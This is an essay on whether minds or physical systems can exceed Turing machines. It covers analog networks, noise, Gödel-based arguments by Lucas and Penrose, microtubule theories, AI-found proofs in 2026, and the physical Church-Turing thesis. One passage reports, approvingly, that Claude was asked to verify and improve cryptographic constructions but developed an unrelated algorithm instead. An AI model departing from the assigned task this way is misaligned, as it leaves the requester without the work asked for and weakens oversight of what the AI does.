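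If the number of steps may grow only polynomially, the networks can solve exactly the problems in the class P/poly. These are the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time if, for each length of input, it receives a string of advice that is at most polynomially long and is the same for all inputs of that length. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the real weights serve as the advice and that the running time determines how much of it the networks can use. Even these idealized networks need exponential time for most yes-or-no problems, and Siegelmann and Sontag thought it unlikely that they could solve the notoriously hard search problems called NP-hard in polynomial time.

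The uncomputable answers are already in the network's weight, so the network doesn't discover them. Somebody would have to know the answers to set the weight. A random weight would almost certainly be uncomputable too, but its digits would be unrelated to the halting problem or any other question.

Siegelmann and Sontag defended real weights by comparing them to physical constants, such as the stiffness of a spring or the friction on a mass hanging from it. Nobody can measure these constants exactly, they may not be computable numbers, and the system's long-term behavior depends on their true values. But Siegelmann and Sontag acknowledged that over any finite time, replacing the constants with fractions could give the same qualitative behavior. They also proved that the result after T steps depends only on the leading digits of the weights, and that the number of digits needed grows at most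 in proportion to T. So for any running time set in advance, a network whose weights are fractions can produce the same result, and so can a digital computer. Real weights have an advantage only over unlimited time, so they don't affect the argument from the finite table of conversations.

### How many answers can a noisy weight hold?

Suppose a weight records which programs stop, using the base-4 digit 3 for each program that stops and 1 for each that doesn't. If programs 1, 3 and 4 stop and programs 2 and 5 don't, the weight begins 0.31331 in base 4, which puts it between 0.8723 and 0.8731 in decimal. Say it is 0.8727. Any number written this way lies between 1/3 and 1/2 if its first digit is 1, and between 5/6 and 1 if its first digit is 3, so comparing it with 2/3 gives the first digit. Since 0.8727 is above 2/3, program 1 stops. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit 3 leaves 0.4908,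 which is below 2/3, so program 2 runs forever. Multiplying by 4 again and subtracting 1 leaves 0.9632, which is above 2/3, so program 3 stops.

Because there is a gap between the two ranges, a digit can still be read correctly if the error is smaller than 1/6. But each multiplication by 4 also multiplies the error by 4. If the weight is off by 1 part in 100 of its full range, the error is 0.01 at the first digit, 0.04 at the second and 0.16 at the third, which is just small enough. At the fourth digit it is 0.64, and the reading is useless. An error of 1 part in 100,000 reaches 0.16 at the eighth digit and 0.66 at the ninth. So the weight can hold three answers at the noise level that von Neumann gave for electrical analog devices. At the level of the best mechanical ones, it can hold eight, which a digital machine could store in eight bits.

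Each further answer needs a device with a quarter of the noise. For fifty answers, the error has to be below about 1 part in 2 × 10^30. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, averaging many readings reduces the error, but only with the square root of the number of readings, so each further answer takes sixteen times as many. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant error in the weight itself.

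### Exact arithmetic

Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale proposed a different model in 1989 to study how hard algebraic problems are. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine stores a real number, with all its infinitely many digits, in each memory cell. It can add, subtract, multiply, divide or compare two numbers exactly in one step.

Uncomputable constants can enter this model as they can in neural networks, so a machine with the right constant can look up the answers to the halting problem. Exact comparison is a second source of extra power. A Turing machine receives only approximations of a real number. If the number is 0, the machine reads 0.000 and then 0.000000, and can never rule out a later nonzero digit. It therefore can't compute even a step function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. Every function that can be computed from such approximations is continuous, as Blanc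 (2026) points out in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine, however, can compute the step function with a single comparison.

Counting every operation as one step also leaves out the work of handling large numbers. If a machine starts with 2 and squares it thirty times, the result has more than a billion binary digits, but the computation counts as thirty steps.

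In another respect, the exact machine is weaker than a Turing machine. With fractions as its constants, it can never produce √2 from the number 2, because finitely many additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions of fractions give another fraction. A Turing machine can approximate √2 as closely as desired. So neither model is more powerful in every respect, and Blanc notes that no equivalent of the Church-Turing thesis unites the various models of computing with real numbers. Ulmann and colleagues regard the exact machine as an abstraction that physical hardware cannot implement. Any voltmeter has the same limitation as a Turing machine, since it can report that a voltage is very close to zero but not that it is exactly zero.

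### A wave that no program can predict

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a more surprising example in 1981. It uses only the standard equation for waves in three dimensions, such as sound waves, with no uncomputable constants or exact comparisons. As Weihrauch (2000) summarizes it in *non-computable waves*, they defined a wave whose height is a computable function of position at time 0 and a continuous but uncomputable function of position at time 1.

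The uncomputable information enters through the slopes of the starting wave. The logician John Myhill showed in 1971 that a computable function can have an uncomputable slope. One such function gives each program its own spot along a line. If program n stops after s steps, the function has a ripple there that has a slope of 1/2^n at its middle but is less than 1/2^s high. If the program never stops, the function is flat there. Running the nearby programs for k steps gives the function's height to within 1/2^k, because any ripple this misses is lower than that. But the slope at the middle of spot n is 1/2^n if the program stops and 0 if it doesn't, so computing the slopes would solve the halting problem.

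In three dimensions, a wave's later height can depend on the slope of its initial profile. Suppose a spherical wave starts from rest and travels at speed 1, and let f(r) be its initial height at distance r from the center. At time t, the height at the center is f(t) + t × f′(t), where f′ is the slope of f. If the initial heights follow Myhill's profile outward from the center, an observer there sees the answers to the halting problem one after another.

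Weihrauch asked whether anyone could use the theorem to build a "wave computer" that beats the Turing machine. The starting wave's heights are computable, so building it doesn't require knowing the answers in advance, as setting the real-valued weight does. But the wave has to be exactly right. An engineer who shapes it only to within 1/2^k could leave out the ripple of any program that stops after more than k steps, and those are the programs that are hard to identify as stopping. A random disturbance of the same height could also add false ripples that are just as steep.

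Weihrauch and Ning Zhong gave their answer in 2002, in *Is wave propagation computable or can wave computers beat the Turing machine?* They proved that a Turing machine can compute the later wave if it receives approximations of the starting wave's slopes as well as its heights. The later wave may be less smooth, so the machine can give its heights but not necessarily its slopes. They proved a similar result for when the difference between two waves is measured by their slopes as well as their heights. Pour-El and Richards's theorem is still correct, but by these standards their starting wave was not computable. The theorem shows that whether a computer can predict this wave depends on what counts as knowing how the wave began, and that a description by height alone leaves out something that affects the outcome.

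### What noise does to these machines

Real weights, exact comparisons and the wave of Pour-El and Richards all depend on arbitrarily fine detail. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen asked what happens if noise disturbs the machine's state after every step. The state is a point in a bounded region, and the noise that moves it can follow almost any smooth probability distribution. The machine has to answer correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin.

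They proved that such a machine can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. This holds however small the noise is and however long the computation runs, even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers. If two states are very close together, noise makes what happens next almost equally likely in both cases, so the machine can't make use of the difference. A bounded region has room for only finitely many states that are far enough apart for the difference to affect the result.

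This makes a noisy analog machine less powerful than a Turing machine, but every real digital computer with a fixed memory is also a finite automaton. In practice, the number of states a machine has matters more, and the theorem sets no useful limit on that number. Maass and Orponen also proved that for any finite automaton, some analog network can do the same job without errors, provided the noise never changes a unit's value by more than some small amount.

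The limits are tighter if large disturbances are possible, however rarely. Maass and Sontag showed in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that no network with feedback can reliably tell whether a string began with 0 if it is subject to Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, and the string can be any length. This holds for networks of any size with any weights, even if the designer knows the noise exactly. For all but finitely many strings, the network's verdict can depend only on a fixed number of symbols at the end.

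The proof tracks how fast the network loses information about its past. At every step, the noise has at least a small chance c of erasing all trace of the previous state. The difference between the effects of two histories therefore shrinks at each step to at most 1 − c times its previous size. If c is 0.001, less than one part in 20,000 of the difference is left after 10,000 steps.

This also applies to digital machines. Michael Rabin had proved the same result in 1963 for machines with finitely many states that can jump from any state to any other by chance. A memory chip in which every bit has some tiny chance of flipping will also eventually lose its first input. Its designers make c so small that this doesn't matter within the life of the machine. The theorem is about what a machine of fixed size can retain forever, and people can't retain information forever either.

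### Robust machines have exactly the power of Turing machines

By the equivalence theorem, analog machines are as powerful as Turing machines, but noise reduces them to finite automata if its size is fixed. A Turing machine can use as much tape as a problem requires. Its analog counterpart is a machine whose noise engineers can make as small as the problem requires, though never zero.

In *Robust computations with dynamical systems*, Bournez, Graça and Hainry called such a system robust if small enough disturbances never change which inputs it accepts. They proved that a Turing machine can decide, for every input, whether a robust system accepts it, provided the system stays within a bounded region, follows a computable rule, and never magnifies small differences by more than a fixed factor per step.

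The proof gives a procedure that a computer could run. The computer confirms a yes by following the system's path until it reaches the accepting region. It confirms a no by dividing the whole region into small boxes and calculating, from the middle of each box, which boxes the system could reach in one step, with an allowance for error. The result is a finite map. If no route on the map leads from the input to the accepting region, the answer is no. If there is a route, the computer tries again with smaller boxes. For a system that isn't robust, this could go on forever, because every map might contain a false route. Robustness guarantees that the false routes disappear once the boxes are small enough, so one of the two searches always ends.

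Bournez, Graça and Hainry (2013) added the converse, that for every problem a Turing machine can decide, some robust system solves it. Robust analog machines therefore have exactly the power of Turing machines. Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani had already reached the same conclusion for several narrower kinds of system in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*.

*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) later measured this robustness and found that precision plays the same role in an analog machine as memory does in a digital one. Suppose the answer for an input of n symbols survives disturbances of size 1/2^q, where q grows only polynomially with n. Then a digital machine can find the answer with memory that also grows polynomially, although it may need a very long time. Blanc has since proved that, under some further conditions, finding these answers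 is as hard as any problem that a digital machine can solve with that much memory.

The restriction to a bounded region matters because a machine with an unlimited range can have the full power of a Turing machine under fixed noise. It can code its tape as a whole number, and noise of a tenth of a unit, for example, is too small to make one whole number look like the next. But a binary tape of 100 squares has 2^100 possible contents, so if the units are volts, the machine needs a range of about 10^30 volts.

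The result also depends on the definition of robustness. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) describes work by Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin, who used a different definition and found that major questions about mixed digital and continuous systems were still undecidable. As with polynomial differential equations, this undecidability doesn't make the systems more powerful than Turing machines.

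### Random bits

In the results so far, noise only reduces a machine's power, but a brain might use randomness as a resource. An infinite sequence of fair coin tosses is almost certainly uncomputable, so a machine with a coin can produce something that no Turing machine can. However, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that a source of fair random bits doesn't let a machine compute any function that a Turing machine can't.

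Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin as it works and gives the right answer with a probability of more than one half. An ordinary program can work out what the machine would do for every possible result of the first toss, then of the first two tosses, then of the first three, and so on. It stops when the cases that lead to one answer have a combined probability of more than one half, and that answer must be right. This takes far longer than running the original machine, since twenty tosses give about a million cases, so the theorem doesn't rule out that randomness saves time. Digital computers can also have a source of random bits, as Turing pointed out.

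A biased coin is different if its bias is an uncomputable number. Suppose the probability of heads is the weight from the earlier example, whose digits list which programs stop. A machine that tosses this coin often enough can estimate the probability and read off the answers, though each further digit takes sixteen times as many tosses. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* shows that networks with random elements can exceed Turing machines in this way. The tosses only reveal information already in the bias. If the probability of heads is a computable number, the 1956 result applies and the coin adds nothing to what the machine can compute.

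### Models and nature

All of these theorems are about mathematical models, which can differ in important ways from the systems they describe. For example, the polynomial equations of chemistry treat a concentration as a continuous quantity, but molecules come in whole numbers. The 2018 survey notes that simulations that count individual molecules often agree with the equations when there are many molecules, but can behave quite differently when there are few. In that case, we can learn little about a cell from a proof about the equations.

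The theorems are most useful for showing what a critic of digital computers would have to find in nature. If a brain has a bounded range of states and the kind of noise that Maass and Orponen describe, then some finite automaton can give the same yes-or-no answers, even if the brain's physical constants are uncomputable. To avoid this conclusion, a critic would have to find more than continuous variation in neurons: either a quantity that carries useful uncomputable information and can be read despite the noise, or a physical process that none of these models describes. According to some proposals, for example, an observer in the spacetime near a rotating black hole could see the result of an endless computation in a finite time. No theorem about a model can rule out such a process in nature, so the question can only be answered through physics and measurements of the brain.

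## Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

Some critics think that mathematicians are evidence for an uncomputable process in nature. Penrose and the British philosopher John Lucas argue that people can recognize mathematical truths that no algorithm can. Nobody has given a more definite answer to the demand for a specification. For any machine proposed as a model of the mind, Lucas and Penrose use a theorem that Gödel proved in 1931 to construct a sentence that the machine can't establish and a person supposedly can.

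### A program that searches for a proof about itself

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check whether a text is a valid proof. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every truth about whole numbers.

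Gödel gave every formula and proof in a formal system a code number, so "this text proves that formula" became a relation between two numbers, which arithmetic can express. He then constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system."

The same idea works with programs. Given a formal system F, we can write a program S that searches all possible texts, in order of length, for a proof in F that S itself never stops. If S finds such a proof, it stops. S can refer to itself because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text.

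Suppose F contains a proof that S never stops. Then S eventually finds it and stops. But F can verify the finite series of steps by which S stopped, so F proves both that S stops and that it doesn't, which makes F inconsistent. If F is consistent, there is no such proof and S searches forever. "S never stops" is then a truth that F can't prove, so it serves as a Gödel sentence for F.

That reasoning is simple enough to carry out within F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then S never stops." If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove that S never stops, which a consistent F can't do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

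### The case against machines

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions, so someone with enough time and paper could write out its workings as proofs in a formal system.
2. The statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
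3. If the system is consistent and includes arithmetic, its Gödel sentence is not one of them.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.
5. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the defender of machines first presents a particular machine, and Lucas replies with its Gödel sentence. If the defender adds that sentence to the machine's axioms, the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. A machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically still works by a finite rule, so it has one too.

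Turing had explored this process in his doctoral thesis of 1938. After adding an infinite series of such sentences, a logician can add the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system and continue. Turing proved that any true statement of the form "this program never stops" becomes provable just after the first infinite series, if someone describes the series in the right way. But the description his method picks is legitimate only if the statement is true, and no program can recognize legitimate descriptions in general. Like the neural network with an uncomputable weight, the process produces the answer only if someone has already supplied it. Turing left recognizing legitimate descriptions to the mathematician's intuition.

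By 1950 Turing gave this objection to machine intelligence little weight. He wrote that people often give wrong answers too, and that catching out one machine is only a petty triumph, since another machine could answer correctly. Lucas replied that the issue was whether any single machine could do everything a mind can, and that one failure, however trivial, was enough to settle it. He admitted that the question the machine fails on is rather niggling. A machine could have general intelligence and still fail on its own Gödel sentence.

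Lucas could have argued from the halting problem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to Turing machines. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), a retrospect on his argument, he explained that Gödel's theorem gave him something more, because it raises the question of truth. Penrose did use the halting problem, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that mathematicians use some algorithm to establish that programs never stop, and that they know the algorithm is sound, meaning that it never certifies a falsehood. They could then construct a program like S, which never stops but which the algorithm can't certify. Because they know the algorithm is sound, they know that this program never stops, which the algorithm can't establish. Penrose concluded that human mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm to find out what is true.

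### Knowing that a system is consistent

Most critics attack the fourth step of Lucas's argument. Before Lucas published, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that a person who studies F can prove only that if F is consistent, then S never stops. F can prove this too. The person outdoes the machine only if they also know that F is consistent.

People have good grounds for believing that some formal systems are consistent. Mathematicians have proved in set theory that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so they know that its Gödel sentence is true. But a computer that starts from the axioms of set theory can produce the same proof. To judge that set theory itself is consistent, mathematicians rely on the plausibility of its axioms and a century of work without a contradiction. This is good evidence, but similar judgments have been wrong. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction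 in Gottlob Frege's foundation for arithmetic. Alonzo Church published a system of logic in 1932, and his students Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser proved it inconsistent in 1935.

Lucas recognized the difficulty, writing, "At best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* collects his answers. Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but said they do so by mistake and give up one side when they notice. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so he argued that an inconsistent machine would be ready to assert anything, while people aren't. He also suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all. However, some of our beliefs could contradict each other without anyone noticing, because nobody has considered them together, and having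 to assume that we are consistent doesn't show that we are.

Lucas's defense also applies to machines, since a program can withdraw its mistakes. Turing told an audience of mathematicians in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," and added that the theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't presented as infallible.

Putnam gave this idea a precise form in 1965. A program asked whether another program will ever stop can first answer "runs forever", then run the other program and change its answer to "stops" if it does. It makes at most one mistake per question and always settles on the truth, even though no program can solve the halting problem. But nobody can always tell whether its current answer is final. Lucas had argued that a machine with provisional beliefs still follows definite rules and so still has a Gödel sentence.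 But there may be no formal system that generates the answers such a machine eventually settles on. Machines of this kind do have a related sentence, but to know that it is true, Lucas would have to know that everything the machine settles on is true.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that even a consistent machine might be unable to find its own Gödel sentence, because it would need to know its own program. Perhaps each of us is a machine whose program is too complicated for people to understand. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help, but help with the calculations would not establish that the program is consistent. Putnam raised a similar objection to Penrose in a 1994 review. Penrose thought it implausible that natural selection had given our ancestors, who had no use for advanced mathematics, an incomprehensible algorithm for doing it, and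 more likely that they had evolved a general capacity to understand. That may well be right, but a general capacity to learn could be a program too. For instance, the learned weights of a large language model are all stored in files, but nobody can tell by reading them which theorems the model would accept.

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose also offered an argument that doesn't require anyone to know the program in advance. Suppose I am the system F, and I know that I am sound. Then F remains sound if I add the statement "I am F" to it. The enlarged system can't prove its own Gödel sentence, but I can see that the sentence is true. I can see this using only my own reasoning and the assumption that I am F, which is all that the enlarged system contains. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever F is.

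The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the trouble comes from claiming to know one's own soundness, which leads to a contradiction even without any mention of machines. The sentence "I do not believe this sentence" illustrates the problem. If I believed it, I would notice that I did and also believe its denial, so I would be inconsistent. If I know that I am consistent, I can conclude that I don't believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so now I do believe it. Penrose answered that he needed certainty only about a narrow class of statements, such as those that particular programs never stop, not about beliefs in general. This restriction avoids Chalmers's paradox, but Penrose still has to reason from "I am F," a statement about the reasoner, and it is hard to see how the restricted certainty covers conclusions that depend on it.

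The logician Solomon Feferman found technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorems. Penrose accepted several corrections but maintained that they left his main argument intact. Like Penrose, Feferman thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he didn't think that Gödel's theorem helped to show it.

C. H. Whiteley gave a simpler reply to Lucas in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. If people can have blind spots of this kind, having one doesn't show that a system is unlike a person.

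### Gödel's either/or

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve. These problems could be as simple in form as whether a particular equation has a solution in whole numbers.

Suppose a finite machine could produce exactly the arithmetical truths that people could establish if they had unlimited time and made no mistakes. By the first theorem, the machine would miss some truth, so people could never establish it either. Therefore, either no such machine exists, or some arithmetical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

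Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, because he shared David Hilbert's conviction that mathematicians can solve every well-defined problem. But he didn't think his theorems proved this. He allowed that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might discover it by experience, although they could never prove that it was equivalent or that it was always right. Benacerraf later described nearly the same possibility. Gödel's either/or concerns idealized mathematicians who never die or make mistakes, so little follows from it about actual brains.

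### Microtubules and gravity

If mathematical insight is uncomputable, something in the brain must be uncomputable too. Penrose looked for it in quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states such as two positions. A measurement finds the particle in only one of them. Standard quantum theory gives the probabilities of the outcomes but no agreed account of how one of them comes about. Penrose proposed that gravity causes the change. In his proposal, a superposition of two arrangements of matter lasts for a time of about

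τ = ħ/E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements. Larger superpositions therefore collapse sooner. Penrose further conjectured that an uncomputable process selects the outcome.

The anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the microtubules of neurons, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometers wide that support the cell and carry material along it. They are made of tubulin, a protein that can change shape. In the theory that Penrose and Hameroff developed in the 1990s, tubulins across many neurons enter a shared superposition, which collapses when it reaches the threshold set by gravity, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness. They calculated that a collapse after 25 milliseconds would need about 20 billion tubulins, and one after 500 milliseconds about a billion.

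Contact with the surroundings normally destroys a superposition much earlier, a process called decoherence. If an ion is in two places at once, the water molecules and ions that bump into it scatter differently from each position, and the superposition soon becomes undetectable. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that in the brain this takes from 10⁻²⁰ seconds, for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, to 10⁻¹³ seconds, for a disturbance traveling along a microtubule. Neurons work on scales of 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds, at least ten billion times longer than these superpositions would last.

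Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analyzed the wrong superposition. He had assumed two states separated by about the width of a microtubule, while the theory needs a separation no larger than an atomic nucleus. They recalculated how long the superposition would last and got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Their correction of the model is fair, but the new time is still at least 250 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds the theory needs before collapse. To close the gap, they suggested that ordered water and the surrounding gel shield the microtubules.

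Some experiments bear on parts of the theory. Physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy looked underground for faint radiation that a simple version of gravitational collapse predicts, and reported in 2021 that there was too little of it. Penrose had never committed to the detailed dynamics behind that prediction, so a looser form of his proposal survives. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilizes microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anesthetic gas. Wiest argued in a 2025 review that such findings support a quantum theory of consciousness. The findings suggest that microtubules affect how anesthetics work, but microtubules have ordinary functions in neurons, and the rat experiment did not look for a superposition.

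Finding a long-lived superposition in the brain wouldn't show that the brain can compute anything a Turing machine can't, because quantum computers use superpositions and still compute only what Turing machines can. Penrose's theory also requires collapse to be uncomputable, in a way that makes mathematicians' judgments more reliable than any program's. Neither he nor Hameroff has described how a collapse in a protein would help anyone recognize that a theorem is true.

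### What digital machines have proved

Gödel's theorem concerns truths that a given system cannot prove, but many people think that finding any deep proof, even one that a computer can easily check, takes insight beyond calculation. AI systems running on digital hardware tested this idea in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many new results from an unreleased model on October 6. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the announcement because of a sign error and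 revised fourteen others. About 42 percent of the main results had versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Turing expected an intelligent machine to produce this mixture of discoveries and corrected mistakes.

Another result from that month contradicted what experts believed. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists had built a large body of theory on the hypothesis that no method could reduce the exponent. A similar hypothesis held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points takes about n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a list of a billion numbers,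 n^1.9992 is only about 1.6 percent less than n², so the new method has theoretical rather than practical value.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the underlying algorithm in a session without any human input. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed the algorithm instead. The algorithm modifies a 1982 method for multiplying tables of numbers so that it skips work needed only for unwanted entries in the result. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success, starting from other formulas. They then simplified and extended Claude's algorithm. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm for 3SUM, with a solution about five pages long.

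The most famous result was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. It is closely related to the statements that Penrose discussed. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the hypothesis is true if and only if every whole number n satisfies

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln Hₙ,

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. As with Goldbach's conjecture, the hypothesis is therefore true if and only if a program that searches for an exception runs forever. No amount of checking could show that it runs forever, so someone had to find a proof.

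Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean on November 20, 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof. Alpöge had worked with Claude. By his account in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he directed the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances using some mathematics he had not mastered. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof.

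The Riemann proof may be the kind of work that people had in mind when they spoke of insight. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. OpenAI's model had earlier proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in that proof. But in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), Keating's first impression of the Riemann proof was that it used something completely different.

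The Riemann proof was a joint achievement, because the models learned from centuries of human mathematics and Alpöge chose the direction. But human mathematicians also learn from their predecessors, and nobody chose a direction for the 3SUM algorithm. The models used digital chips to combine and extend what they took from human work, so it is no longer plausible that finding deep proofs requires a non-digital process.

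These results do not refute Lucas and Penrose, because their argument never implied that machines couldn't find such proofs. A very simple program can find every theorem of a formal system by generating all possible texts in order of length and checking whether each is a valid proof. It would eventually reach the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the search is hopeless in practice. Even if each of the proof's 17 million lines had only one character, chosen from 100 symbols, there would be 10^34,000,000 texts of that length to check. Claude's contribution was to find a proof with a feasible amount of computation. Lucas granted in 1961 that machines might one day outdo human minds at almost everything, and he could still point to the Gödel sentence of whatever system a machine uses.

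Lean has a Gödel sentence and cannot prove its own consistency. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities note that this guarantee depends on set theory. A mathematician who trusts set theory therefore knows something that Lean alone can't prove. A computer given the consistency of set theory as an extra axiom can prove it. If set theory is consistent, neither the mathematician nor the computer can prove that axiom from set theory itself.

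## Whether physics allows what no digital computer can simulate

The Church-Turing thesis is about what a clerk can calculate by rote. As the philosopher Jack Copeland points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it implies nothing about what a machine or a bodily organ can do, because these may work in ways that no clerk could follow. Since the 1990s, Copeland has objected that many philosophers write as if Turing proved that a computer can simulate a brain.

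Some of Copeland's examples come from the best-known authors in the field. Daniel Dennett wrote that Turing had proved that a universal Turing machine can compute any function that any computer can. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that a standard computer with the right program and enough memory and time "can compute any rule-governed input-output function". The halting problem is a counterexample to their claim. Searle also relied on the Church-Turing thesis in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, concluding that it is trivially true that a computer could simulate the brain's operations. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini reports his astonishment at finding the mistake in his own encyclopedia entry, where he had used the thesis to infer that computers can reproduce mental processes.

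Searle argued that a computer can simulate anything that someone can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. That is true if a clerk could carry out each step, but nobody has shown that the brain works entirely by such steps. A precise mathematical description of the brain might contain an uncomputable function, and Copeland considers it an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need one. The computer scientist Allen Newell inferred a limit on all machines from the fact that Turing's, Church's and several other definitions picked out the same functions. But those definitions were all meant to describe what a person can do by following a method, so their agreement is not evidence about what machines can do.

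The missing premise is that the laws governing the brain are computable, at least to the accuracy that matters for behavior. The physical Church-Turing thesis would supply it, but that thesis is a claim about nature and needs evidence from physics. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, a critic of computational theories of mind, cites Copeland's warning and asks defenders of those theories to stop using Church-Turing as if it settled the debate. His request is fair, but the warning only removes a bad argument that brains can be simulated. It gives no reason to think that brains do anything uncomputable.

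### Machines with discrete parts

In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, made an argument about machines rather than people. According to Copeland's revised entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument assumes that a machine's parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size and come in a limited number of basic types. It also assumes that no signal travels faster than some maximum speed. What happens to a part at the next step therefore depends only on its immediate surroundings.

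The Game of Life, a grid of squares devised by the mathematician John Conway, shows why a machine like this is computable. Each square is on or off, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbors. Nine squares have 2^9 = 512 possible patterns, so a table with 512 entries specifies the whole rule. The squares all change at once, and although a Turing machine cannot do this directly, it can work through them one at a time and write the new states on a fresh stretch of tape. Gandy proved that Turing machines can calculate the behavior of every machine that satisfies his four axioms.

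The proof depends on the speed limit. Newtonian physics has no maximum speed, so one part could respond at once to arbitrarily many others, and no finite table would cover every case. Gandy acknowledged that his conclusion does not hold for some Newtonian machines. He also excluded what he called "essentially analogue machines", a class that many critics of digital computers think includes brains. His axioms also rule out some discrete machines, including some whose parts do not update in step with one another. His theorem therefore strongly supports the physical thesis for one large class of machines, but it does not cover the class in dispute.

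### A principle of physics

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine that works by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite system that could physically exist. This principle covers continuous systems as well. Such a machine works in steps, only a finite part of it moves or affects the motion during each step, and the rule for that motion has a finite description. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original, even statistically.

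Deutsch regarded this as a principle like the conservation of energy. No single observation can refute it directly, but physicists should give it up if a theory that contradicts it passes its own tests. He likewise held that calculators can add only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects whose behavior matches addition.

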